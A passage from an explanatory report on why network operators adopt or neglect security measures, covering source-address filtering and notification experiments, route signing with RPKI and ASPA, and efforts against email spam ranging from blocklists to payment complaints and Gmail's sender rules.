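An operator can filter by keeping a list of permitted addresses, which someone must update by hand, or by having routers check each source address against their routing tables. Either way, filtering takes time and skill, and a mistake can cut off paying customers. The risk is greatest for networks that carry traffic for other networks, because a customer with several providers may legitimately send packets from addresses it has not announced to all of them.

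The operator gets little in return, because attackers can still use unfiltered networks to attack it. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) added in *SAVing the Internet* that customers usually cannot see whether their provider filters, so a careful provider does not gain a better reputation either. The incentives resemble those in the earlier payoff example with ten networks, but the real case is harder. In the example, each filter did the same amount of good. A real attacker needs only a few unfiltered networks, so the early filters leave fewer places to launch an attack from but do not end the attacks.

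Many operators filter despite these incentives. Lone and colleagues examined 334 internet providers in 61 countries and found that 250 allowed forgery from at least part of their address space. Larger providers left a greater share of it open, while providers' prices and revenue made no significant difference. Even a very large provider receives only a small part of the benefit from its own filter, and it has more equipment to configure. This may explain why the finding is the opposite of what Olson's theory might suggest, since he expected the largest members of a group to supply the common good.

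### What the Spoofer project measured

The longest record of which networks filter out forged addresses comes from the Spoofer project. CAIDA, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, runs it with outside colleagues. Since 2005, volunteers have installed a program that tries to send packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network does not filter properly. In May 2016 the project released a version that repeats the test automatically, and the number of tests rose from about 170 a month to more than 10,000.

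*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the previous year let forged packets out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

Selfishness cannot be the whole explanation. The project also tested whether networks block packets that arrive from outside with a forged internal source address. This filter protects the network that installs it, yet at least two thirds of the tested networks lacked it. Ignorance and neglect evidently matter too, so telling operators about the problem might help.

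By December 2018 the project had sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test. Fixes did not rise after each batch or fall when the emails stopped, and Luckie and colleagues concluded that the emails had no measurable effect on outgoing forgery. In April 2018 the project also began to name open networks in monthly messages to operators' public mailing lists. Fixes then rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. The share of open networks that fixed the fault within a year rose from 21 to 31 percent in Brazil and from 16 to 24 percent in the United States.

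Public embarrassment may have produced the improvement of about 50 percent in both countries, which would be a notable success for a community with no power to punish. But the study only compared one period with the next, so it could not rule out other causes. Brazil's internet registry was running a training programme for operators at the time, and other influences may have gone unnoticed. Luckie and colleagues wrote that an experiment with randomly chosen groups would be better.

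### The randomized trial

Lone, Frik and colleagues, including Luckie, ran that experiment in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (2022). To find unfiltered networks without volunteers, they looked for misconfigured devices that forward a request for a domain name without replacing the original sender's address. They sent such a device a request. If the answer came from a server outside the device's network, that network had let out a packet with an outside address, so it was not filtering.

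The trial covered 2,320 operators. A control group received nothing, and the others received one of eight treatments:

- a private email, in three versions;
- a message in the same three versions that the researchers asked national computer emergency teams to pass on;
- a notice on an operators' public mailing list;
- in Brazil, an email in Portuguese from NIC.br, an organization that operators there know and trust.

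One version of the message gave only the facts and instructions. Another added that 75 percent of the world's operators already filtered. The third told the recipient that it suffered fewer attacks because other networks filtered, and asked it to filter in return. The first messages went out in October 2020, reminders followed in December, and the researchers monitored the networks until the end of February 2021.

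| Message (mailing lists excluded) | Operators | No longer open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 345 | 112 | 32.5% |
| Facts only | 637 | 206 | 32.3% |
| "Most others already filter" | 472 | 150 | 31.8% |
| "Return the favour" | 539 | 175 | 32.5% |

About a third of the networks stopped showing the fault whether or not anyone had written to them. Without a control group, the researchers could have credited their emails with several hundred fixes. Some of the changes were not fixes, because a network also dropped out of the scans when someone switched off or repaired the misconfigured device. This affected all the groups about equally, so it may have obscured a small effect but cannot have hidden a large one. Given the margins of error, the emails could have raised or lowered the rate by up to about a fifth.

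The public mailing lists did slightly better. The Brazilian list group beat its control group by a margin that was barely statistically significant, but one such result is unremarkable among so many comparisons. Across all countries, the estimated gain from a mailing list was 25 percent, with a margin of error from no effect to about 60 percent. Naming networks in public may still help, but the trial removes the main reason for believing that the notices caused the earlier doubling, since many networks improve without them.

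A survey afterwards drew only 32 replies, probably from the more interested operators. Ninety percent of respondents had already known their network lacked the filter, and two thirds said installing it was their job. They most often blamed a lack of technical knowledge or time. These answers suggest that the emails mostly reached people who already knew about the problem and had put off fixing it.

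### Quarantine

The result was very different when the sender of the message could also restrict the recipient's connection. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a European internet provider with about two million household customers. Some customers had devices at home that answered requests from anyone. Attackers use such devices to amplify a flood of traffic, which, as with the missing filter, mostly harms strangers.

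The provider put some of these customers in a "walled garden", where their web browsers could open only a page explaining the fault and a few approved sites. Space was limited, so others received only an email, and many received nothing. Chance largely determined each customer's group, which made the arrangement close to an experiment. The fault disappeared for 87 percent of the quarantined customers, 75 percent of those who received only an email and 53 percent of those who received no notice. Devices that appeared in the scans only briefly inflate the last figure, so the true gap between notified and unnotified customers was probably wider.

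The penalty was mild. Customers who were cut off could release themselves by filling in a form and pressing a button. Two thirds did so, but 86 percent of them had also dealt with the fault. Being cut off made the message hard to overlook and gave people a reason to act at once. About 11 percent of the notified customers complained about the disruption.

Comparing the two studies does not directly test email against quarantine, because changing a setting at home is much easier than reconfiguring a network's routers. But the studies also differ in that a provider can cut off a household, whereas the researchers and emergency teams who wrote to network operators had no power over them.

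### Who could put pressure on a network

The larger carriers that connect smaller networks to the rest of the internet are best placed to act. Lone and colleagues suggested that these carriers should refuse to connect networks that allow forgery. Carriers have disconnected networks for other abuses. In 2018, Hurricane Electric and IP Telecom cut off Bitcanal, a company that had repeatedly taken over other networks' addresses. But a carrier that turns away a careless customer loses revenue, and most of the benefit again goes to others.

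Governments could make networks liable for attacks that start in them, but Luckie and colleagues saw two obstacles: the difficulty of tracing an attack to its origin, and the presumption in US law that networks are not responsible for traffic they only carry. The US National Science Foundation tried a gentler approach between 2014 and 2016, when it encouraged universities applying for network grants to deal with forged addresses in their plans. This had no visible effect. Of 22 universities that later won these grants, 3 still allowed forgery in 2019, compared with none of 10 that had won unrelated grants.

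Luckie and colleagues concluded that the remaining networks would probably change only if equipment makers switched the filter on by default. Jacobson's algorithms had spread in much the same way.

### How many networks still allow forgery

The newest large measurement looks much worse than the Spoofer figures. In March and April 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 3,310 networks and found that 84.2 percent had no filter on outgoing packets. Their method was right in 99.4 percent of the cases they could check, but it works only in networks that contain a certain kind of misconfigured device, and these may be run less carefully than average. The Spoofer project has the opposite bias, because people who have never heard of the problem are unlikely to volunteer.

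The two samples hardly overlap, since the Spoofer project had tested only 5 percent of the newer study's networks during the previous year. The jump from a quarter to 84 percent therefore doesn't show that filtering has collapsed, and neither number is a good estimate for the internet as a whole. Both samples show that forgery is still possible from many networks.

A network can take years to fix this fault. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), one of the monthly messages to North American operators, listed a network called ACS-INTERNET that had first let out a forged packet in a test in September 2016. The report recorded no improvements that month in the United States or Canada. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) listed the same network as repaired, nine and a half years after the first failed test.

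### How a route is hijacked, and how a signature helps

The internet consists of nearly 88,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, which add their own network numbers and pass the announcement on, so each copy lists the path back to the origin. The protocol does not check whether the network that originated the announcement holds the addresses.

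Suppose a university announces a block of 1,024 addresses and another network announces 256 of the same addresses. Routers prefer the more specific announcement, so traffic for those 256 goes to the other network, which can read it, discard it or impersonate the university's servers. This is called a route hijack, and it can be malicious or the result of a typing error.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies the missing check. Five regional registries hand out internet addresses and certify who holds them. A holder can then sign a route origin authorization, a record that names a block of addresses, the network that may announce it and the smallest piece into which that network may divide it.

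Signing has an effect only if other networks compare incoming announcements with the signed records and reject those that conflict. If the university has signed a record for its own network number, a router that checks will discard the false announcement of 256 addresses. If it has not, the router will find no record and accept the announcement, as it would have before RPKI existed.

### Why signing spread further than filtering

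In 2022, signed records covered about a third of the routes under IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system. They passed one half on 1 May 2024 (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). On 29 June 2026, they covered 67.43 percent of all routes under IPv4 and its successor, IPv6, combined, according to a Hurricane Electric count cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

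The main difference from address filtering is that a network that signs its routes, such as a bank's or a cloud company's, makes its own addresses harder to steal. The benefit grows as more networks reject false announcements, and most of it has come from a handful of companies. By 2022 all but two of the largest carriers rejected invalid routes, and in April 2024 one of the two, Zayo, began to reject them from its customers as well.

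There is good evidence that rejecting invalid routes works. Europe's registry and Snijders announce some invalid routes alongside valid ones so that anyone can compare how far each travels. The invalid ones reach far fewer networks. Madory and Snijders had earlier estimated that an invalid label cuts a route's reach by a half to two thirds, and they found that the average reach of such routes fell by a further 24 percent between the start of 2022 and April 2024. These figures measure how far bad routes spread, which is closer to measuring harm than counting signatures is, but they do not count the thefts and outages that the rejections prevented.

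Signing is also fairly easy. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) reports that the registries run websites where members can create records, and that some cloud companies require their customers to sign. By early 2025, 49.3 percent of the organizations that received addresses directly from a registry had signed for at least some of them. Planning the records can be difficult for organizations that have passed addresses on to customers. But about 47 percent of the unsigned IPv4 routes needed little technical work to sign, and coverage would have risen by 7 percent if ten organizations had signed theirs.

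Network operators have been slower to reject invalid routes than to sign their own. According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), valid records covered 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes in February 2026, but only 26.6 percent of the points from which researchers test the internet were behind networks that reject invalid routes. APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, explained that signing carries little risk, while operators who reject routes worry about dropping legitimate traffic. Rejecting invalid routes keeps a network's customers from reaching an impostor, but the operator also receives the complaints when someone else has made an error in a record.

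Those errors can be serious, and they can do more damage as more networks enforce the records. In January 2024 a hacker used a stolen password, "ripeadmin", to log in to the registry account of the telecom company Orange España and alter its records. Networks around the world then rejected the company's genuine routes, and one route's reach fell below 20 percent. While North Korea was introducing these records, a faulty one cut off the country's tiny internet.

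### China's rollout

China was the largest gap in this system until 2026. Between April and July, the share of its routes covered by signed records rose from 4 to 81 percent, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs*, an analysis by the network monitoring company Kentik. The national registry, CNNIC, published the records for the country's main carriers. The number of authorizations it issued rose from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July, and the number for China Mobile's backbone network rose from 100 to 20,761. Coverage across the Asia-Pacific region rose from 55 to 77 percent.

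One national body, acting for a few very large carriers that the Chinese state controls, achieved in under four months what years of advice and example had not. This was not emergent coordination, and it resembles the Defense Department's order to switch to TCP/IP more than the spread of slow start. It was also easier than deploying address filters would be, because a registry can publish records centrally, while a filter needs changes on each network's routers.

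### Forged origins and the missing check on paths

A signed record covers only the origin of a route, and an attacker can forge the origin. On 17 August 2022, an attacker announced 256 of Amazon's addresses and listed an Amazon network as the origin, with the attacker's own network next on the path. Amazon's record allowed announcements that small, so routers that checked it marked the route as valid. The addresses served Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency. The attacker showed its users a fake site and stole about $235,000 in two and a half hours.

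Catching this requires checking the path. In 2017 the IETF published a method for doing so, BGPsec, in which every network along the path signs the announcement. Hardly any networks use it, because each must take on the burden of signing and gets little protection until most others do the same.

A newer design, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), requires less of networks. Each network signs a list of the carriers it buys service from, and routers can reject a path that runs through a carrier missing from the list. ASPA would have exposed the false Amazon route, which included a connection that did not exist. It also catches many route leaks, in which a network passes on genuine routes it should not have shared.

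APNIC (2026) reported that about 0.5 percent of networks had published such a list at the beginning of 2026. The number had risen from 87 to 556 during 2025, as registries began to support the records. The IETF had not yet finished the specification at that point. By 26 July 2026 the number was 2,229, or 2.54 percent. Like signed origins, the lists take little effort to publish and protect the publisher once large carriers enforce them, so they are more likely than BGPsec to spread without compulsion.

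### A voluntary pledge

Operators can publicly commit to a set of good practices by joining Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a programme that the Internet Society, a non-profit organization, began to build in 2014. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MANRS recommends address filtering but does not require it, and that members make up 1.6 percent of networks.

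The early results were poor. In 2019, 159 of the 205 member organizations had pledged to filter forged addresses. Among members' networks, 11 percent failed Spoofer tests that members had probably run on themselves, while 25 percent failed tests that more likely came from ordinary visitors, about the same as the 22 percent among networks in general. In measurements from 2025, members filtered more often than others, which Wang and colleagues credit to the programme's continued work. Members also had higher coverage of signed routes in May 2024, at 71 percent compared with a little over half worldwide.

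Neither lead shows that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Operators who already take security seriously are most likely to join, and they would probably have signed and filtered more than average anyway. A fair test would follow networks from before they joined and compare them with similar ones that stayed out.

China Telecom's record is mixed. It was involved in several major route leaks in the decade before it joined in late 2020, and Kentik knows of no major leak through a Chinese carrier since. But on 1 April 2026, more than five years after the company's pledge, its main network had only four signed authorizations. By 20 July, after the national registry acted, it had 2,768.

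### American pressure since 2024

The US government has mostly used advice, money and the prospect of regulation. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation paid for the Spoofer project, so even its public naming of careless networks relied on state support. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, proposed that internet providers draw up plans for signing their routes and rejecting invalid ones. Gouda and colleagues call this a proposal in one passage and a ruling in another, but it was a proposed rule, which binds nobody until the commission adopts it.

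The threat may have prompted some American providers to act, but worldwide coverage did not surge. It grew by roughly 8 percentage points a year between 2022 and May 2024, and by fewer than 6 a year from then until February 2026. Nearly all the largest carriers were already rejecting invalid routes two years before the commission's proposal.

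## Blocklists, filters and law against email spam

Mail providers had good reason to fight incoming spam, or unsolicited bulk email, without anyone ordering them to. Filtering it out protects their own users, who notice when it is done badly and can move to a competitor, whereas a network that filters out forged addresses mostly protects strangers. Stopping spam at its source is harder, because the companies that host spammers, connect them to the internet or process payments from their customers earn money from them and suffer little from the spam.

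### Why spam pays

Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can profit even if nearly everyone ignores the message. In the spring of 2008, researchers in San Diego and Berkeley measured how few responses a spammer needs.

The researchers studied Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers under someone else's control. Storm's operators passed orders to the machines sending spam through other infected computers. The researchers ran eight of these go-betweens and changed the links in some of the spam the botnet was already sending. Anyone who clicked a changed link in an advertisement for Storm's online pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the shop, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

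| Stage of the pharmacy campaign (26 days) | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

That is one buyer for every 12.4 million addresses. The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers had handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's network, so they scaled up and estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $9,500 a day while it ran, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned that these figures came from one botnet and very few sales.

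Whether this was profitable depended on who owned the botnet. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, so sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what the orders were worth. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and paid only to maintain their software. If so, their profit margin may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt them. Operators of mail servers around the world bore most of the remaining cost, since their machines had to accept or reject hundreds of millions of messages that led to 28 sales.

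Large providers already filtered well. Of the pharmacy messages sent to test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached a Gmail inbox, 2 in 100,000 a Yahoo inbox and none a Hotmail inbox. But better filters can cause spammers to send more. If filters improve from catching 90 percent of spam to 99 percent, a spammer must send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of readers, and a botnet makes that cheap. The volume of spam sent is therefore a poor measure of the harm to users, although it reflects the burden on mail servers.

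### Collective bans on Usenet

Mass advertising became a serious problem on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web, before it overwhelmed email. In April 1994 two immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in several thousand groups. Users sent so many complaints that the lawyers' internet provider could not keep its mail server running, and the provider closed their account. This was the kind of banishment that Johnson and Post would soon recommend. But the lawyers said the advertisement had brought in about $100,000 of business, and they published a book advising others to follow their example.

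Volunteers then began to delete such posts. Usenet's software let the author of a post cancel it on every server, and because most servers did not check who had sent the cancellation, volunteers could cancel other people's posts too. They chose which posts to cancel using a score called the Breidbart Index, which is the sum of the square roots of the number of groups each copy of a message was posted to. Twenty copies, each posted to a single group, score 20 in total, while one copy posted to nine groups at once scores 3. A score above 20 within 45 days generally counted as spam. The index did not depend on a message's content, so the volunteers avoided many arguments about it.

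Administrators had a harsher measure, the "Usenet death penalty", for internet providers that tolerated spammers. They cancelled or refused every post from the provider's customers. They imposed it on UUNET, one of the largest American providers, in August 1997 and on CompuServe that November. Both companies acted against their spammers, and the bans ended within days.

The bans put pressure on a provider because its innocent customers lost their audience along with the spammers. The provider could also end a ban quickly by policing its own accounts. The same method did not work for email because nobody can cancel a message on another organization's mail server.

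### How a blocklist works

Mail administrators instead began to share lists of addresses that send spam. The engineer Paul Vixie and his colleagues launched an early one, the Realtime Blackhole List, in 1997 through their Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). Steve Linford founded Spamhaus, which became the best-known publisher of blocklists, the following year. A mail server typically consults a list as follows:

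1. A computer with the network address 192.0.2.99 connects and offers a message.
2. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result (99.2.0.192, followed by the list's name) as if it were a website.
3. If the list contains the address, the lookup returns a code, and the server rejects the message or treats it as suspicious. If not, the lookup finds nothing and the message goes on to the next check.

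A blocklist's publisher never handles the email itself, and the owner of each mail server decides whether to use the list. A server that uses one immediately receives less spam, whatever other servers do, so blocklists could spread through emergent coordination. But as more servers rely on the same list, its publisher becomes a gatekeeper who can cut a sender off from much of the world's email with a single entry.

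The researchers who infiltrated Storm also checked how well the Composite Blocking List tracked its infected computers. Of the 40,864 that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point. About three quarters of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the remaining listed computers appeared within an hour and a half. Most destinations accepted fewer messages from a computer once it was on the list, though other filters may have contributed. Many smaller destinations seemed to have no effective protection.

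Blocklists also stop mail from people who have done nothing wrong. Several customers may share one address, or an innocent customer may inherit an address from a spammer. Some publishers have deliberately extended an entry to a provider's other customers so that those customers would demand action from the provider, much as the Usenet bans did. The owner of a blocked address can ask for its removal, but the publisher usually decides. Administrators who lose too much genuine mail can switch to a more careful list, which gives publishers a reason to avoid mistakes, but senders cannot choose which list a recipient's provider uses.

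Some marketers went to court instead, and several sued MAPS in 2000. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketer in Illinois, won an $11.7 million default judgment against Spamhaus, which was based in Britain and had stopped defending the case. A federal appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011 because e360 could not prove its losses.

### The disconnection of McColo

A blocklist keeps messages out of mailboxes but leaves the spammer online. In November 2008, two carriers went further and disconnected a company that many spammers depended on.

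McColo rented out servers in California, and its customers included the controllers of several of the largest botnets. Spamhaus and others had warned about it for years. The *Washington Post* then showed evidence that security researchers had gathered to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* reports that Hurricane Electric cut the company off within an hour of looking into the matter, and by the end of 11 November McColo was offline. No court or regulator had ordered the carriers to act. They could have done so much earlier, but acted only when a newspaper was about to publish the story.

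The computers remained infected, but many no longer received commands. Google (2009) measured a 70 percent drop in spam. Microsoft's *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets* reported that total mail arriving at the company's servers fell 40 percent in a day, and quoted the security firm IronPort, which saw spam fall almost two thirds. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put the drop in attempted deliveries at about 60 percent, but noted that other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent.

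Much of that disagreement came from where people measured. Blocklists had already been stopping most botnet spam, so an organization that counted only what got past them saw little change. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Total spam fell, but the amount that blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion, which is consistent with this explanation. Some customers' mail systems rejected messages to nonexistent addresses, and these rejections dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. The disconnection therefore reduced the load on mail servers more than it reduced the spam reaching users who already had good filters.

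The drop in spam also did not last. On 15 November McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia, and the botnets sent spam for several hours until Telia ended the arrangement. By January, spam had risen 156 percent since November. If Google counted that increase from the low point, spam had returned to about 77 percent of its old level. Google (2009) reported that it was fully back by the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection.

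Later disconnections achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN was disconnected, and in two days after another host, Real Host, was cut off, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Computerworld's *spam recovers from knockout blow* reported that spammers seemed to be building sturdier botnets and avoiding hosts as conspicuous as McColo. Spamhaus expected disconnection to lead the gangs to infect more computers to replace those they had lost, and assumed that it had set back criminal investigations of McColo's customers.

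Opponents of spam then began attacking the botnets directly, sometimes with help from the state. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order against Rustock, one of the botnets that McColo had hosted, and US marshals helped seize the servers that controlled it.

### Opt-out lists and the CAN-SPAM Act

Marketers had meanwhile offered a voluntary solution. In 2000 the Direct Marketing Association, an American trade body, opened a list where people could register their email addresses, and its members agreed not to send them unsolicited advertising. The scheme could restrain companies that valued their membership, but not spammers who advertised counterfeit pills through infected computers, because they had never joined and had no reputation to protect.

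Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. The law allowed unsolicited commercial email but prohibited false sender information and misleading subject lines. Senders had to include a postal address and a way to opt out, and to honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The act also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a stricter California law that would have required consent in advance. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue violators, but ordinary recipients could not. The European Union, by contrast, had adopted a rule in 2002 requiring marketers to get consent before emailing individuals.

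The act told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to consider a national do-not-email registry. The FTC had opened a popular registry against telemarketing calls in 2003, but in June 2004 it advised against one for email. It argued that spammers would ignore the registry or use it as a directory of working addresses, and that the authorities would struggle to identify them. The commission wanted a reliable way to identify a message's sender before it considered a registry again.

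The telephone registry worked better because a telemarketer usually had a business that the authorities could find and fine, whereas a legal right not to receive messages gives little protection against senders nobody can identify.

In December 2005 the commission reported to Congress on the act's first two years. It concluded that legitimate marketers had largely adopted the required practices and that the law had given the authorities and internet providers a useful tool. It also found that less spam was reaching inboxes, and credited better filtering. The commission asked Congress for more power to cooperate with foreign agencies, which Congress granted a year later.

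The report does not establish how much spam the law prevented, because filters improved over the same two years and there was no similar country without the law for comparison. On 23 April 2008, more than four years after the act took effect, Google's business filtering service blocked an average of 194 spam messages per user, its highest daily figure up to then. The law probably did more to improve the behaviour of identifiable companies than to reduce the total amount of spam. It could still hurt spammers whom the authorities found. In October 2008, for example, the FTC persuaded a court to freeze the assets of a large international spam operation.

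### Following the money

Spammers could hide from the law and replace a lost server, but to sell goods to Western customers they generally had to accept credit cards. The San Diego and Berkeley researchers therefore traced spam to the banks that handled the payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected 968.9 million links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited sites that accounted for 98 percent of them. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and identified 45 sales organizations in these markets, which generally supplied the online shops and paid spammers a commission.

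A single spam sale could involve five countries. On 27 October the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a domain name registered in Russia and led to a shop hosted on a computer in Brazil, while the payment page came from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the order arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

The researchers attempted 120 purchases with special payment cards, whose issuer told them which bank received the money. Card issuers authorized 76 of the purchases, and 56 went through completely. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95 percent of the spam for these goods. This figure assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its shops, which was true of nearly all the repeat purchases.

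Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace:

| What the seller loses | What a replacement required, around 2010 |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Less than $1 if bought in bulk |
| Web server | From about $30 a month at a host that resisted complaints |
| Bank account for card payments | At least five days and often weeks, plus fees and a deposit |

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the foreign banks would work quickly, since the sales might be legal where those banks operated. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could update the list of these banks by making a few test purchases, faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

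### Complaints to the card networks

Brand owners soon tried a related approach. They would buy something from a shop that sold counterfeits of their products, find out which bank took the payment, and complain to Visa or MasterCard. The card network would tell the bank to deal with the seller or face fines and, ultimately, the loss of its right to handle card payments. The White House official responsible for intellectual property took part in the negotiations that set up this complaints procedure. In June 2011 Visa also tightened its rules, classifying online pharmacies as high-risk and raising its fines.

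McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 pharmacy sellers and 15 software sellers for about two years, during which they completed 429 purchases. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The next purchases from the same seller show what happened after an account fell out of use, with or without a complaint:

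| Next purchase from the seller | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. This could be expensive, because banks withheld part of a risky seller's revenue for months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. But complaints did not make pharmacy sales more likely to stop. The result for software looks stronger but covers only 16 accounts.

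Other evidence supports the software result. One large software company pursued every new account the sellers opened, so banks had little reason to accept them. In late November 2011 a seller called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that every such programme had closed. The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and brand owners' complaints about it were less thorough.

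### How the sellers adapted

Because complaints depended on test purchases, sellers tried to screen out the investigators. Fourteen pharmacy sellers telephoned customers before processing their orders, and some asked for a driving licence or a copy of the credit card. One began requiring a prescription. These checks also drove away real buyers. After one seller began requiring photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

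Other sellers exploited the fact that only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Two software sellers removed the complaining company's products but stayed with their banks and kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Several pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents.

Some sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 about 90 percent of pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for medicines, but in the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Others tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without much success.

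The campaign worked as well as it did partly because brand owners could protect their own sales with test purchases that cost a few tens of dollars each. Any reduction in spam also benefited others, but brand owners had no reason to pursue it beyond their own products. McCoy and colleagues measured bank accounts and failed purchases rather than messages, so their results cannot be used to determine how much less spam people received. Sellers who lost their Visa accounts may also have continued through MasterCard, which the study did not cover.

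### Checking who sent a message

The FTC had wanted a reliable way to identify senders, which email originally lacked. A mail program can put any address in the "From" line, just as a computer can write a false return address on a packet, so a fraudster can send a message that appears to come from a bank. Engineers have since added three checks.

- Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the recipient's server checks the sending server against it. The check uses a return address that readers do not normally see, so the fraudster can pass by putting a different domain there.
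- With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server adds a digital signature, which the recipient's server verifies with a key that the bank has published. The signature proves which domain signed the message, but the fraudster can sign with a domain of his own.
- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes both gaps. It requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank can also ask recipients to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

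None of these checks determines whether anyone wants the message, and a spammer can register a new domain and pass them all. But authentication lets a mail provider judge a domain by the mail it has sent in the past, and makes it harder for a spammer to impersonate a domain with a good reputation.

SPF and DKIM date from the mid-2000s and DMARC from 2012. A domain owner who adopts them gets some protection from impersonators, but only at providers that run the checks. If a company forgets to list an outside firm that sends its newsletters, those messages are more likely to be marked as spam, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. The incentives resemble those for signed internet routes, where the benefit also depends on enforcement by others.

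### Gmail and Yahoo set terms

Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all incoming mail in 2022. The number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75 percent, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). The same announcement introduced stricter rules, which Yahoo supported, for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to use all three checks, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and process those requests within two days.

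Senders also had to keep complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the limit at a spam rate of 0.3 percent, or 30 spam reports for every 10,000 recipients. These rules are stricter than the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows ten business days to honor an opt-out request and sets no limit on complaints.

Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that set up authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail sells authentication services and so has an interest in the rules' success, but its count also shows how many domains had lacked these records even though the standards had been free to use for years. In October 2024 Google told *Forbes* that Gmail users were receiving 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion that year, and that 50 percent more bulk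 senders were following good security practices.

The 65 percent figure is a better measure of compliance than of harm. Some of the missing messages were probably forgeries, but others were ordinary newsletters whose senders added the required records and kept sending. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) offers a closer measure of harm, reporting that Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credited the drop to security features it had launched over the year, and it had also introduced new AI filters, so the contribution of the sender rules is unknown.

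The rules' effect on senders is much clearer. Google and Yahoo changed the practice of millions of domain owners within months, because a business that cannot email their users loses much of its audience. The two companies acted as gatekeepers, enforcing standards that engineers had developed by consensus. In November 2025 Gmail tightened enforcement further, delaying and rejecting more mail from senders who broke the rules.

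### What remains, and who decides

The security company Kaspersky classified about 45 percent of the world's email as spam in 2025. Three decades of bans, lists, lawsuits and standards have not stopped people from sending spam, but most of it never reaches a reader. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even if both figures are right, up to 15 million a day could still get through, and those may be more dangerous than the old advertisements for pills. Wen's list of common scams in 2024 includes false invoices and extortion threats that include the victim's home address.

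Email would be close to unusable without filters, so the case for them does not depend on a precise estimate of their effect. Providers built them mainly to keep their users, and needed little threat of law to do so. Large providers have an advantage because they see more mail and get more complaints to learn from. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users.

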